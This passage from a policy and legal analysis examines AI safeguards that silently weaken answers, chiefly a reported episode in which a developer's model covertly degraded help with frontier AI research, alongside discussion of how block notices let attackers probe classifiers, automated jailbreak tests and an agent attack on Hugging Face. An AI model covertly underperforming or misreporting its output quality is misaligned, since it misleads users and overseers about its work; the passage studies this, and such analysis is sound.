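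EU law also requires a dominant position, but a dominant company has more obligations. Under the *Bronner* judgment (1998), a company that refuses to share something it built for its own use normally breaks the law only if rivals can't do without it. In 2025, the EU's Court of Justice relaxed that requirement in a case about Android Auto, a platform Google had opened to other companies' apps. A leading model that thousands of businesses can already connect to looks more like an open platform than a private facility. A dominant developer might therefore have to justify shutting out a rival even if the rival could use another model. The court accepted that security can justify a refusal, but a developer would have to show that its safety argument was genuine.

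It isn't clear whether weakening answers counts as refusing service. EU courts have been more willing to intervene when a dominant company serves a rival on unfair terms than when it refuses outright, so covertly weakening answers could be riskier than openly blocking them. No court or competition authority appears to have decided this question for an AI model, or to have found that a developer dominates the market for leading models.

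Developers that share information about distillers face a more immediate risk, because the laws against agreements between competitors (Section 1 of the Sherman Act and Article 101 of the Treaty on the Functioning of the European Union) apply even to companies that don't dominate a market.

**Platform rules.** The EU's Digital Services Act comes closest to requiring a trigger notice. Article 17 requires a hosting service to give users a "clear and specific" statement of reasons when it restricts them for providing content that is illegal or breaks its terms. The statement must give the facts, name the term or law involved, disclose any use of automated tools and explain how to challenge the decision. The duty covers account suspensions and partial suspensions of a service. It applies whether the rule being enforced protects the public or the company's revenue.

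If Article 17 applied to AI models, providers would have to give reasons to a customer banned for suspected distillation, and switching a customer to a weaker model might count as a partial suspension. A hidden restriction on frontier development would then be very difficult to defend. But Article 17 covers hosting services, which store information at a user's request. A chatbot stores conversations and uploaded files, though its main job is to generate text. Software developers who send single requests to a model may not be asking it to store anything. No EU court appears to have settled the question. Even if chatbots count as hosting services, a court might hold that a classifier that blocks an answer restricts the model's output rather than the user's information.

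### Would silently weakened answers mislead customers?

Suppose a developer deliberately weakens its model's answers to some requests without telling the affected users, and describes the practice only in a technical document of several hundred pages, as Anthropic briefly did in June. Suppose the developer also says in its launch announcement that customers should expect full performance unless they see a message about a fallback.

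In the United States, Section 5 of the Federal Trade Commission Act forbids deceptive practices. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC) set out its test for deception in a 1983 policy statement. A practice is deceptive if it involves a statement or omission that is likely to mislead customers acting reasonably and is material, meaning likely to affect what they buy or do. The FTC doesn't have to prove that the company intended to deceive.

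The argument for a breach is that the announcement would mislead reasonable customers about the affected requests. The information is material to people who build AI systems because, had they known, they might have chosen another model or spent less time looking for mistakes in their own code. The technical document may not protect the developer, since under the FTC's statement accurate fine print may not be enough to correct a misleading claim.

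An earlier case about mobile phone data supports this argument. The FTC sued AT&T in 2014 for selling "unlimited" data plans and then slowing the connections of customers who used a lot of data. AT&T had disclosed the practice in some places, but the FTC argued that this was inadequate. AT&T settled in 2019 for $60 million and agreed to disclose such limits prominently. Because of the settlement, the courts never decided whether AT&T had deceived its customers.

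The developer has a reasonable defence. The FTC judges a claim aimed at a specialised group by how that group would understand it, and the affected customers are mostly technical people, some of whom read system cards. Readers found the June passage within an hour. The developer could add that its terms already prohibited building competing models, so it had promised nobody help with that. If only 0.03% of traffic is affected, it might also argue that the restriction would not change an ordinary customer's decision.

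These points help the company most if its announcement makes no claim about performance. A company that doesn't mention a rare restriction can argue that customers had no expectation about it. If it tells customers how to recognise reduced performance and that method doesn't work, rarity is a weaker excuse. The contract terms don't fully answer the complaint either, because the restriction also covered academics and others who weren't building a competing product. On these facts, the FTC would have the better argument, but it would be unlikely to pursue a company that corrected the problem in two days.

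The consequences could also be modest. The FTC usually can't fine a company for a first deceptive act under Section 5, but it can obtain an order forbidding the practice and seek penalties if the company violates the order. States have their own laws against deception. Some let customers sue, but the customers would have to show which of their answers the safeguard had weakened, and only the developer would have records of that.

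The main EU rule is the Unfair Commercial Practices Directive of 2005, which protects consumers. It forbids traders to omit or hide material information that the average consumer needs, or to provide it unclearly or at the wrong time, if this is likely to lead the consumer to a decision they would not otherwise have made. It also forbids presenting a product in a way that deceives the average consumer about its main characteristics, including the results to expect from it, even if every statement is factually correct.

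A disclosure on page 200 of a technical document looks like hidden information. French authorities used the same rules against Apple, which agreed in 2020 to pay €25 million for not telling iPhone owners that software updates could slow down phones with old batteries. Like a weakened model, a slowed phone still works, so its owner may blame something else.

But Apple's updates affected many ordinary consumers, while the average buyer of a chatbot subscription doesn't train language models and would probably have subscribed even knowing about the restriction. The developer could therefore argue that it withheld nothing the average consumer needed. The answer might change if the developer had aimed its advertising at students or hobbyists who build models, because a court would then consider the average member of that group.

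Most affected customers are businesses, which the directive doesn't cover. A separate EU directive forbids advertising that deceives businesses and is likely to affect their economic behaviour, so the false claim in the announcement could still be a breach. Whether the omission alone is a breach would depend more on national law. Germany, for example, forbids companies from misleading other businesses by withholding material information.

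The claim of full performance is the developer's greatest weakness in both the United States and the EU. Without it, a case against the developer would be uncertain in the United States and difficult under EU consumer law. Neither the FTC's test nor the EU's depends on whether the safeguard protects the public or the developer. If Fable 5's biology classifier had secretly weakened answers while the company promised full performance, biologists could have made the same argument. The developer could reply that secrecy made the classifier harder to evade. That might justify leaving out technical details, but the claim of full performance would still be false.

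The table lists the developer's duties under the laws discussed above.

| Law | Duty | Who receives the information | Main exceptions | Who enforces it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, Article 55, with the Code of Practice | Assess and reduce systemic risks, test safeguards, report serious incidents | AI Office and independent evaluators; a summary for the public where needed | Public summary can omit sensitive security and commercial details | European Commission |
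| EU AI Act, Article 53 | Explain the model's capabilities and limitations | Businesses that build the model into their AI systems | Trade secrets and confidential business information | European Commission |
| California SB 53 | Publish and follow a framework; publish transparency reports; report incidents | Public; Office of Emergency Services | Trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety, national security | Attorney General |
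| New York RAISE Act, from January 2027 | As in California, with faster incident reports | Public; Department of Financial Services | As in California | Attorney General; the department for filing failures |
| Illinois SB 315, audits from 2028 | As in California, plus an annual independent audit | Auditor sees full documents; state and public get a redacted report | As in California | Attorney General |
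| US law on deception | Do not mislead customers about anything material | Customers | None for a misleading claim | FTC; states and some private plaintiffs under state law |
| EU law on misleading practices | Do not deceive consumers or hide material information from them; do not mislead businesses in advertising | Consumers and business customers | Allowance for limited space or time | National authorities and courts |
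| Contract law | Provide the service as agreed | Customer | Disclaimers, which are weaker against EU consumers | Courts |
| Competition law | Do not abuse market power or collude with rivals | No general duty to disclose | Objective justification, such as security | Competition authorities and courts |
| EU Digital Services Act, Article 17, if it applies to AI models | Give reasons for restrictions | Affected user | No contact details for the user | National regulators; the Commission for the largest platforms |

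## Does telling users that a safeguard acted make it easier to defeat?

None of the laws above requires a trigger notice, so developers decide whether to send one. Their most serious reason not to is security, since a notice that helps honest users also helps attackers.

### How a notice helps an attacker

Someone trying to get past a classifier rarely succeeds on the first attempt. If the system announces each block, the attacker knows that the wording failed and can try another. A single notice reveals little, but hundreds can reveal roughly which requests the classifier blocks. Published research has shown that automated attacks can exploit this kind of feedback.

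A silently weakened answer is harder for an attacker to learn from. The attacker has to work out whether the answer is poor because of a safeguard, the model's limits or bad luck. That takes longer and is difficult to automate, because a program needs a clear sign of success or failure.

A developer that sends notices therefore needs a classifier that can withstand repeated attempts to get around it. The quickest way to get one is to block a broader range of requests, so that a dangerous request is still blocked after small changes. But this also blocks more harmless requests.

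Anthropic made this argument in its June apology for hiding the frontier-development restriction. The company also said, in the statement Willison reprinted, that invisible safeguards could be "targeted more narrowly", which let it launch quickly with very few false positives. By this reasoning, secrecy was partly meant to benefit innocent users because fewer of them would be flagged, although those who were flagged would not find out.

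Anthropic's next steps fit that account. Its revised system card says that, to launch sooner, the company put the classifiers' robustness and coverage ahead of precision, and its spokesperson warned of more false positives. But Anthropic gave no false-positive rate for either version of the restriction, so outsiders can't tell how much wider the visible one is.

Anthropic's test of the cyber classifier provides some evidence of how well a visible safeguard can resist attack. Anthropic built an automated attacker from an earlier model, Opus 4.7, and gave it up to 400 turns to make Fable 5 complete short hacking tasks. The attacker got plenty of feedback, because it could go back and try something else whenever the classifier blocked it. The attacker got Fable 5 to complete 5% of the tasks, compared with 57% for Opus 4.8 and 73% for Opus 4.7 under their usual safeguards.

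Outside testers had mixed results. The UK AI Security Institute got answers to single harmful questions within a few hours. After about two more days, it could sometimes get several steps of an attack, but not a complete long one. The bug bounty found no universal jailbreak, but this is weaker evidence on this point than it looks, because participants couldn't rewind a conversation after a block or automate their attempts through a direct connection to the model. Those limits made feedback much less useful to them. Anthropic makes the fairly modest claim that the classifiers should withstand several days of continuous attack by top experts.

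A visible safeguard can therefore take a lot of resources to defeat, but a skilled team can make progress against it. None of these tests compared the same safeguard with and without notices, so they don't show how much difference notices make.

### Mistakes that nobody can see

Users can't report an error they don't know about. Understanding AI's *Anthropic’s Fable is the most locked-down public model we’ve ever seen* describes a test the day after Fable 5's launch in which asking "What is protein?" made the system switch to a weaker model. By the time the article came out, the same question got a normal answer. Interconnects' *Claude Fable 5 and new AI safety fables* reports that examples of oversensitive cyber and biology filters were already spreading online. Users could not have collected such examples if the classifier had been hidden.

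It is less clear how much these reports improve classifiers. The fix for the protein question may have had nothing to do with the article. Anthropic didn't mention user reports when it explained its August biology update, although it asked for more feedback. A developer can also review its own flags, even when users don't see them. But a reviewer may not be able to tell whether a question about training infrastructure came from a rival or a university, which the user could explain.

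A better example comes from OpenAI in February 2026 and involves a misuse safeguard. In *Ask HN* (2026), a post on Hacker News, a subscriber to the programming assistant Codex reported that the model had suddenly become slower and felt different one afternoon. The subscriber turned on detailed logs and found that GPT-5.2 was answering instead of the newer GPT-5.3-Codex. OpenAI's *Cyber Safety* explains the likely reason. The company reroutes suspected cyber work to the older model, and its detectors can mistake ordinary development for cyber work.

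In *Introducing GPT-5.3-Codex*, a thread on OpenAI's forum, other users complained about false triggers, and one quoted the company's plan to start notifying people. By the end of April, according to the blog post *Codex CLI Cyber Safety* (2026), Codex displayed a notice when it rerouted a request and had a command for reporting mistakes. Before that, users had to read technical logs to find out which model they were using. OpenAI seems to have launched the safeguard before the notices were finished, rather than leaving them out for security.

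Safeguards that act without telling users also make evaluations unreliable, an objection Will Brown raised in June. On Terminal-Bench, a test of command-line work, Fable 5 scored 84.3% and Mythos 5 scored 88.0%. Anthropic could explain the gap because it had counted how often a safeguard handed the rest of the task to Opus 4.8, which happened in 20.9% of Fable 5's trials. Outside testers can also count these fallbacks when they are visible, but they can't count answers that a safeguard weakened without notice.

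The 17 very long engineering problems in FrontierSWE include designing new optimisers, the methods that adjust a model during training. This is close enough to frontier development that a tester could wonder whether the June restriction applied. Nobody has shown that the restriction distorted a published result, and it was in place for only a few days. Anthropic could also have given selected testers an unrestricted version, but that would not have helped academics who test the public model on their own.

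A developer could gradually extend a hidden safeguard to more subjects, though there is no evidence that Anthropic did this in June. Outsiders might notice a decline in the model's performance without being able to tell what caused it, because a model can seem worse for many reasons. Goldman recalls that developers complained earlier in 2026 that unannounced changes to Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, had made it perform worse. Trigger notices help, but each user sees only their own, so someone still has to collect them or the developer has to publish totals.

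### Would a determined rival notice anyway?

The hidden restriction was aimed at companies with money and skilled staff, which knew to look for it because Anthropic had described it in the system card. They could have tested for it by giving the model tasks with measurable results, such as making a program run faster, and comparing its work inside and outside the restricted area. A student training a small model would be much less likely to run that test. Bystanders like the student may therefore have been misled for longer than the targeted companies when users weren't told that the restriction had acted.

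But a rival that had never used the full-strength model would have had nothing to compare the weakened model with, and models give plenty of bad answers to difficult research problems even without a safeguard. A rival that suspected interference would also have had to check everything the model produced, which would have served the restriction's purpose of slowing rivals down.

The Codex case doesn't settle this, because the subscriber discovered the model switch in a log that named the model. Anthropic's June design kept the same model and would have left no such trace. Nobody appears to have publicly proved from the answers alone that the restriction had weakened them. The accusations of sabotage in November also show how hard it is to tell deliberate weakness from ordinary failure. Not telling users probably would have delayed a determined rival, but nobody has measured for how long.

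### How many of the people flagged are innocent?

The distillation example above, with 100 attacks in a million requests and a 0.1% false-positive rate, applies to any rare misuse. Suppose each attack comes from a different person and the classifier catches 99% of them.

All three numbers are assumptions. The number of attackers is invented, and other safeguards may have different false-positive rates from the distillation classifiers. The detection rate is close to the cyber classifier's result of 407 out of 410 on one test, though that test didn't involve people disguising their requests.

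The classifier then flags 99 attackers and about 1,000 harmless requests, so only about 9% of its flags are correct.

With the detection rate held at 99%, the result depends heavily on how rare attackers are and how narrow the classifier is, as the table shows.

| Attackers per million requests | False-positive rate | Attackers flagged | Harmless requests flagged | Share of flags that are correct |
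|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.1% | 10 | 1,000 | 1% |
| 100 | 0.1% | 99 | 1,000 | 9% |
| 100 | 0.01% | 99 | 100 | 50% |
| 1,000 | 0.1% | 990 | 999 | 50% |

If the safeguard is visible, the 1,000 innocent users in the main example know at once that something happened. They can rephrase the question, accept the weaker model's answer, go to a competitor or complain. If it is silent, they get a worse answer and assume it is the model's best. Engadget's *Anthropic backtracks on policy that 'sabotaged' researchers' work* reports that users worried about having spent money on such answers. The lost time could be worse, since a programmer might spend a day looking for a mistake that the safeguard introduced.

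Anthropic argued, however, that a hidden classifier could be narrower. The estimate of 0.03% of traffic that Willison (2026) preserved in *If Claude Fable stops helping you, you'll never know* counts rivals and bystanders together. If traffic means requests, that is 300 in a million, and the false-positive rate would have been no higher than about 0.03%, well below the rate in the example.

Suppose a visible safeguard wrongly flags 1,000 requests and a hidden one only 100. If users lose five minutes to each visible mistake and two hours to each hidden one, they lose about 83 hours in total to the visible safeguard and 200 to the hidden one. The hidden safeguard wastes less time overall only if users lose less than 50 minutes, on average, to each of its mistakes. These times are invented too, and a weak answer to a casual question may waste no time. But an error in the code for a long training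 run could waste days, and people who were never flagged also lose time if they can't rule out the safeguard as the cause of a problem.

### Why hide this safeguard and not the others?

In the June design, Anthropic made the safeguards for biology and cybersecurity visible but hid the one for AI development. Critics found this odd, because if silence makes a safeguard harder to defeat, Anthropic should have wanted it most for biology and cybersecurity, where a failure could do the most harm. A silent cybersecurity safeguard could, for example, have made Fable 5 appear to search a program for flaws but report only trivial ones.

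One possible answer is that Anthropic had more experience detecting some kinds of use than others. It already ran classifiers for chemical and biological weapons on all its recent leading models, and it based the cyber classifier on the same approach. It had presumably done less work on recognising frontier AI development, which fits its statement that hiding the restriction let it launch sooner.

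Experience is only part of the explanation, because Anthropic had another way to launch quickly. For biology, it started with a very broad visible classifier and narrowed it later. Anthropic says waiting for a better one would have delayed the model by weeks or months. It could have done the same for AI development, but a classifier that blocked nearly all work on AI would have angered many of the programmers who pay for Claude. Anthropic may have wanted to avoid that for commercial reasons as well as to spare innocent users.

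A better answer is that falling back to a weaker model sets a known limit on what an attacker can get. The cyber classifier triggered consistently in every capability test, so Anthropic concluded that Fable 5 gave attackers no more help than Opus 4.8, whose abilities it had already measured. That conclusion would be much harder to draw about a version of Fable 5 made somewhat less useful, because the amount of weakening could vary between requests. Slightly worse help is enough to slow down a rival, but a slightly worse plan for a biological weapon might still work.

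False answers are also more dangerous in some fields than in others. If Fable 5's review of a hospital's systems wrongly listed no serious flaws, the security team might leave those systems open to attack. A researcher who starts a badly designed training run because of a false answer usually loses time and money.

Anthropic has publicly given only the reasons about speed and precision. The other two reasons make its choices look more consistent, but they also weaken the general case for secrecy, because the company relied on safeguards visible to users where a failure would be worst.

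Anthropic does use some safeguards against biological and cyber misuse that act without notifying the user, but they detect misuse rather than alter answers. *Scaling Misuse Detection with Self-Assessment* (Zhang, Xia and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that prompts Claude, after each response, to assess the safety of the conversation. The assessment covers what kind of harm might be involved, how urgently a person should review the conversation, and why. On Fable 5, the system catches 78% of the conversations that a stronger classifier flags as potentially harmful, and 94% of the high-priority ones, with a false-positive rate of 1%. Since June, it has revealed large-scale misuse that other methods missed.

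According to Business Today's *Anthropic explains how Claude flags conversations that may involve harmful activity*, users don't see these assessments, and the assessments don't block anything. This makes a false-positive rate of 1% tolerable. The system would flag 10,000 out of a million harmless conversations, ten times as many as the classifier in the example, but those users would still get the full answer. They would lose some privacy, because Anthropic may keep flagged conversations for investigation.

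Silent monitoring denies attackers feedback without misleading anyone about the quality of an answer. However, it works after the model has responded, so it can't stop a dangerous answer from reaching the user. It can still help Anthropic ban someone who is planning an attack over several weeks.

### Secrecy about design and secrecy about action

Security engineers have long followed the cryptographer Auguste Kerckhoffs's 1883 principle that a cipher should stay secure even if the enemy knows everything about it except the key. Designs tend to leak, and a system that depends on a secret design fails when that happens. Openness also lets outsiders find flaws that the designer missed.

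Anthropic partly follows this principle by publishing its cyber list and keeping an open channel for reporting jailbreaks. It also publishes its system prompts, the standing instructions Claude receives before a conversation, and doesn't treat getting Claude to reveal them as a security problem.

The principle has limits for classifiers because they have no key to replace. If a cipher's key is stolen, its owner can quickly change the key and keep the same design. A classifier's protection depends on the boundary it learned from its training examples, and that boundary always contains some errors. Anyone with a complete copy of the classifier could search for those errors privately and without limit, and the developer would have no account to ban. Fixing the errors can be slow. Anthropic spent several weeks rewriting its biology classifier's rules and retraining it. Developers therefore have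 good reason to keep the classifier, its training examples and its exact threshold secret.

This reasoning is a much weaker case for keeping secret whether a safeguard acted. A notice reveals the result of only one request, and the developer can count and limit attempts because requests pass through its own system. The notice can include the category, such as cybersecurity, without revealing which phrase triggered the classifier or how close the request came to passing.

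*Codex CLI Cyber Safety* explains that OpenAI can reroute all requests from a Codex account with repeated flags until the user goes through a vetting programme or the restriction expires. This hinders attackers, who need many attempts to find the safeguard's boundary, while most innocent users rarely trigger it. The main exceptions are security professionals, whose daily work may look suspicious. Attackers can also spread their attempts across many accounts, as distillers already do, so this method works only if the developer can spot accounts that act together.

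OpenAI's later set of checks on accounts with risky activity gives users a button that retries a request with a faster, less capable model. OpenAI says that Codex "will not silently switch models through this control", but this promise doesn't cover other safeguards.

Developers have the strongest security reason to withhold a notice while they are investigating an attack in progress. While Anthropic was watching MiniMax's distillation campaign, for example, a notice might have led the people behind it to hide their activity better. But that reason lasts only as long as the investigation, and it justifies silent monitoring more easily than altered answers. A customer who was mistakenly suspected and given deliberately weakened answers would still need to know afterwards which work to check.

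## Should a developer's commercial stake bring stricter review?

In June, Anthropic alone decided whose work the frontier-development restriction would cover and whether to tell them. Anthropic also sells the kind of model that the restriction stops others from building. Some people think this makes the restriction the company's own business, like a shop's choice of locks. Others think a company shouldn't decide what a restriction covers without an outside check when it makes money from that decision.

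### Reasons to leave commercial safeguards to the developer

A developer loses money if its distillation defence fails, so it already has a strong reason to find and fix failures, and an outside inspector would add little. The potential victims of a biological weapon, by contrast, can't test the biology classifier or switch to a safer supplier, so someone else has to check it for them.

A company may also choose its customers. Mowshowitz thinks it is reasonable, legally and otherwise, for Anthropic to stop rivals from using its best product to build competing models. In Stratechery's *Anthropic’s Safety Superpower*, the business analyst Ben Thompson is far more suspicious of the company but doesn't object to this either. In Interconnects, Lambert accused Anthropic of "market entrenchment" but accepted that it was acting within its rights. He found the visible biology and cyber filters frustrating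 but consistent, and asked why requests about AI research didn't get the same kind of classifier.

A company that openly refuses a customer normally loses business, because the customer goes to a competitor. A customer who gets a secretly weakened answer keeps paying, so the company loses nothing. Willison objected to a model corrupting its replies in this way purely to slow down research that might conflict with Anthropic's goals. A company's freedom to choose its customers supports open refusals but not the June design.

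The argument also weakens as the excluded group grows. *Thoughts on Claude Fable’s silent safeguards* (2026), a post on the forum LessWrong, points out that Anthropic's consumer terms forbid developing competing products, "including to develop or train any" AI models. According to the post, this wording is broad enough to cover all AI research. Anthropic decides whether to enforce that reading or a narrower one, in which the phrase only gives an example of a competing product and a student could train a model to recognise birdsong without breaking the terms.

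The trade-secret argument is just as common for misuse safeguards. BSA (2024), a software trade association whose members include OpenAI and Microsoft, made this argument in response to draft US government guidance on the misuse of AI models. BSA wanted to let companies keep test results and data sources out of public reports. It warned that letting outside experts experiment freely with a model could create new vulnerabilities and expose proprietary technology. It also asked the government to recognise that in-house testers are reliable.

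A biology classifier contains trade secrets too, so secrecy is no reason to review commercial safeguards less strictly than others. Secrecy mainly affects who should see the information. BSA itself accepts that a regulator may need sensitive material during an investigation, provided the regulator keeps it confidential. Relying only on in-house testers would leave nobody outside the company to check their work, even when the results are unwelcome to their employer.

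*The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025) lists trade secrets and security among the interests often set against transparency, but argues that there is still room to improve one without immediately harming the other. *The Pitfalls of "Security by Obscurity"* (2025) notes that debate about AI often returns to the idea that hiding how a system works protects it, an idea security engineers have argued about for much longer.

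*Who Can Say No?* (2026) suggests a practical compromise: AI companies would publish information about governance rather than capabilities. For a distillation defence, that could mean publishing who approved the rules, how many customers appealed against a ban and how many appeals succeeded. None of this would help a rival train a model, and the company could still keep secret the patterns it uses to detect distillers.

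### Who pays for a classifier's mistakes?

A developer that sets a classifier's boundary has to weigh missing harmful requests against blocking harmless ones. Its choice depends on how much of the loss from each kind of error it bears itself. Two examples with invented figures show the problem.

Suppose a slightly stricter cyber classifier would prevent one more attack, which would cost its victims $1 million. The developer expects to bear only $50,000 of that, through legal costs and bad publicity. The stricter setting also wrongly flags 100 more requests, each costing the developer $1,000 in lost business and the user another $1,000. The change is worth making overall, because it prevents $1 million of harm at a total cost of $200,000. But the developer would save only $50,000 and lose $100,000, so it keeps the current setting.

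Suppose a stricter frontier-development restriction would keep the developer from losing $100,000 in sales to a rival. It would also wrongly flag 100 more requests from academics, each costing the developer $100 in fees and the academic $2,000 in wasted work. The developer gives up $10,000 to keep $100,000, so it tightens the restriction. The academics lose $200,000, and most of the money the developer keeps would have gone to the rival.

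The developer has a conflict of interest in both cases. It has a commercial reason to let the cyber classifier block too little, so a reviewer should look hardest for attacks that get through. With the frontier-development restriction, the developer has a reason to block too much, and the reviewer should look hardest for people it shouldn't have stopped.

Anthropic's treatment of AI research ability shows how both pressures can affect a single decision. In June, the company judged that Mythos 5 had not reached its safety policy's threshold for accelerating AI progress, which would have brought Anthropic extra obligations. Yet it considered the model capable enough to justify stopping rivals from using it for that purpose, a tension Mowshowitz noticed. This may be innocent, since the threshold is very high and a careful company might take precautions well before a model reaches it. Still,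 Anthropic set a higher bar for restricting itself than for restricting others, as one would expect from a conflict of interest.

A developer also has a reason to exaggerate distillation attacks. Lambert wrote in June that Anthropic hadn't disclosed enough about Chinese distillers for its claims to be fully believable, although people in Washington were already seriously discussing action against those companies. OpenAI has since reported the July campaign, but it has the same interest in government action.

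Another difference is that legislators have named biological and cyber attacks as harms that developers must guard against, but no public body appears to have asked Anthropic to restrict help with building language models. The EU's Code of Practice comes closest by listing automated AI research as a possible source of systemic risk. The legislation gives the biology and cyber classifiers some legitimacy that the frontier-development restriction lacks. But the laws leave developers to decide what to block, so they didn't require Anthropic to block almost every biology question.

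### The fear of concentrated power

Some critics worry more about who ends up controlling AI than about wasted research time. *Thoughts on Claude Fable's silent safeguards* argues that a few people at Anthropic moved AI research overnight from a normal use of Claude to a category alongside bioterrorism. It calls withholding a model that speeds up AI development a "pulling up of the ladder", because this makes it harder for other companies, academics and open-source developers to catch up. Neyshabur, the former Anthropic researcher Goldman quoted, thinks concentrating these abilities slows scientific progress and harms humanity overall. Lambert doesn't expect such a powerful technology to remain under one private company's control, and considers an open ecosystem much safer.

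Ball called the policy "shockingly hostile", according to Understanding AI. In his post about monopoly, he wrote that the policy strengthened other people's suspicions, but he did not say he shared them.

Thompson goes further, concluding that Anthropic thinks nobody else should build leading models and therefore wants the final say over AI in general. The June restriction is weak evidence for such a broad claim, because Anthropic still let rivals use its older models and had no power over what they built without Claude. Schneier (2026), in *Anthropic’s Fable and the State of AI*, estimates that other leading models are at most a few months behind and open-source models less than a year. If he is right, withholding one model's help wouldn't concentrate much power by itself.

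That could change if AI greatly speeds up AI development, because even a short lead could then grow. But the company's safety argument depends on the same assumption. If Fable 5 helps model builders only a little, restricting it does little to concentrate power or to slow down careless developers. If it helps them a lot, Anthropic has a serious reason to withhold it from others, and they have a serious reason to worry that Anthropic keeps it for itself. Anthropic can't reasonably assume a large effect when defending the restriction unless it also does so when answering its critics.

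### Misuse safeguards can serve the business too

Severe harm to third parties is a good reason to have experts test a biology or cyber classifier confidentially, but it doesn't remove the developer's financial interest. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) describes a "structural conflict of interest" in companies that judge the safety of their own products, including pressure on safety teams to limit their tests or approve a model early to meet a launch date. It adds that a less cautious company can make the same safety claims as a careful one at lower cost. If customers can't tell the difference, the careful company gets little reward for its extra work.

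The simple example above implies that developers will make misuse safeguards too weak. Fable 5 doesn't fit that well, because Anthropic launched it with a biology classifier so broad that it angered paying customers. Anthropic may have acted out of concern. It may also have expected to bear far more of the harm from a biological attack than the small share in the example, since an attack could destroy the company. The US government added another reason for caution when it restricted Fable 5 three days after launch (Center for AI Safety, *Anthropic Releases Fable, the US Government Restricts it*). Developers seem more likely to under-protect against smaller harms that are hard to trace to a particular model, such as a ransomware attack on one company.

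Developers can also gain by overstating how dangerous their models are, because a dangerous model seems more capable. Schneier calls Anthropic's April announcement of Mythos "obviously self-serving" and says some people were sceptical because few could verify the company's claims. He also says a UK group found a publicly available OpenAI model just as powerful. Thompson sympathises with the cynics but finds it believable that Mythos was unusually good at finding security flaws. A reviewer who had tested the model without its safeguards could help settle such disputes.

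A misuse safeguard can also give the developer something valuable, such as the customer data that Anthropic keeps for 30 days. Thompson points out that the company promised not to train on this data but did nothing to guarantee it, such as storing the data with a third party. He suspects the data will eventually prove too valuable not to use. There is no evidence that Anthropic has broken its promise, and its later system for storing some of the data with the customer reduces the temptation. But the example shows that safeguards against misuse can overreach for commercial reasons as well.

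### What could security agencies judge?

Biosecurity and cyber agencies are best placed to judge whether a blocked answer would have helped an attacker, partly because they have secret intelligence about what attackers are trying to do. They could also test some of the claims developers use to defend commercial safeguards. For example, an agency could measure how much a model speeds up AI research, or whether a distilled copy loses the original's protections.

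Government officials are less suited to deciding whether a company has treated a rival or a university fairly. They also have biases. They are more likely to be blamed for an attack than for research that never happened, so they may accept too many false positives. The government is also a customer. Thompson recalls that Anthropic had recently clashed with the US Department of War, which wanted to use Claude for any legal purpose, while the company wanted limits on surveillance and autonomous weapons.

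### What could competition and consumer authorities judge?

A consumer authority can compare what a company told its customers with what it did. It can also demand internal documents, which a reviewer who depends on the company's cooperation can't do. The FTC confirmed on 30 September that it was investigating OpenAI, Anthropic and other AI companies over possible harm to consumers. Ruberry (2026) notes in *US watchdog to investigate AI labs for potential consumer harms* that this came a day after technology leaders signed a self-regulatory accord at the White House.

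The FTC has since subpoenaed both companies for documents about security incidents, safeguards and marketing, according to Engadget's *FTC subpoenas OpenAI and Anthropic following safety failures*. So a consumer protection agency could end up checking whether a misuse safeguard works as advertised. When the investigation became public, the FTC had not said whether it had found any violations.

The FTC also enforces competition law. *FTC Opens Probe of AI Giants Anthropic, OpenAI Over Consumer Risks* (Keith, 2026) contrasts the current investigation with the agency's 2024 inquiry into how partnerships between AI developers and large cloud companies affected competition. A competition authority looking at the frontier-development restriction could ask who lost access, whether they had good alternatives, and whether the company's internal discussions were mostly about danger or about rivals.

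Neither kind of authority has the expertise to decide whether a virology question is dangerous. Both usually act after the harm, and an investigation could outlast the model it concerns. They may also face political pressure. The FTC's chairman sits on a White House AI task force that Engadget says seems more interested in American leadership than in regulation.

### What could independent auditors judge?

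An auditor with confidential access could measure both kinds of error in the same classifier by examining a sample of flagged requests and looking for harmful ones that got through. The auditor could also check whether the safeguard matches the company's public description. Brundage and colleagues propose this kind of access for safety and security audits, with auditors publishing conclusions that outsiders can rely on without seeing the confidential information.

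Their proposal would need changes to deal with commercial safeguards. It covers misuse, unintended behaviour by AI systems, information security, and social effects such as addiction, but not competition. An auditor might examine a distillation defence under information security, which includes model theft. But that would mainly show whether the defence was strong enough, which the developer already has every reason to ensure. The auditor also needs to check whom the defence wrongly blocks. If a company weakens answers on purpose, that would be hard to count as unintended behaviour.

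Auditors also need a standard to apply. An auditor could find that, say, 30% of the requests flagged by a frontier-development restriction came from universities. But legislators or a competition authority should decide whether a company has to serve those universities.

Cost is a smaller obstacle, at least for large companies. Brundage and colleagues estimate, with great uncertainty, that a basic audit would cost $300,000 to $600,000 and a more thorough one $1 million or more. A company at California's $500 million revenue threshold for large developers would spend 0.2% of its annual revenue on a $1 million audit, and the leading companies would spend a much smaller share.

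Auditors can have conflicts of interest too. *Third-party compliance reviews for frontier AI safety frameworks* (2025) warns that a reviewer who sells a company other services may not be independent, and that mistaken findings can mislead the public or unfairly damage the company. Brundage and colleagues say that lead auditors should own no shares in the company they audit and that their pay shouldn't depend on the result. They also want the industry to find ways of paying auditors that don't depend on the audited company, because an auditor may still go easy on a company to get hired again.

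The people best qualified to audit a commercial safeguard may work for rivals or have had their own research blocked. One partial solution, used in mergers, is a "clean team", whose members see confidential information but stay out of decisions where it could create a conflict.

A closer form of review puts the evaluators inside the company. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (Charnock, Williams and colleagues, 2026) describes two early attempts. In March, one METR employee spent three weeks attacking part of the system that monitors Anthropic's internal AI agents, and found several previously unknown vulnerabilities. In July and August, METR and Redwood Research, another AI safety organisation, spent six days at OpenAI investigating an attack by its agents on the AI platform Hugging Face, but couldn't question the model involved. Neither assessment examined how a safeguard treated customers,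 but evaluators with similar access could.

Charnock and colleagues would let the developer redact only narrowly defined sensitive information. The evaluator would keep editorial control and tell readers whether a redaction affected the report's conclusions. Serious unresolved concerns would go to the company's board or another oversight body, and eventually to the government. That order makes sense for safeguards against misuse. But with a safeguard that protects the developer's commercial interests, the board oversees the business that benefits from any overreach, so evaluators should be able to go to a competition or consumer authority much sooner.

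*Who Can Say No?* argues for several partly independent overseers, each with its own powers. The frontier-development restriction shows why one might not be enough. An auditor could measure whom the restriction flags, a security agency could test how much the model helps AI developers, and a competition authority could decide whether the exclusion is justified. They would have to agree in advance on what they may share. Otherwise, a non-disclosure agreement could stop an auditor from telling the competition authority that a restriction meant for rivals mostly blocks universities.

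## How should a safeguard that serves both safety and business be classified?

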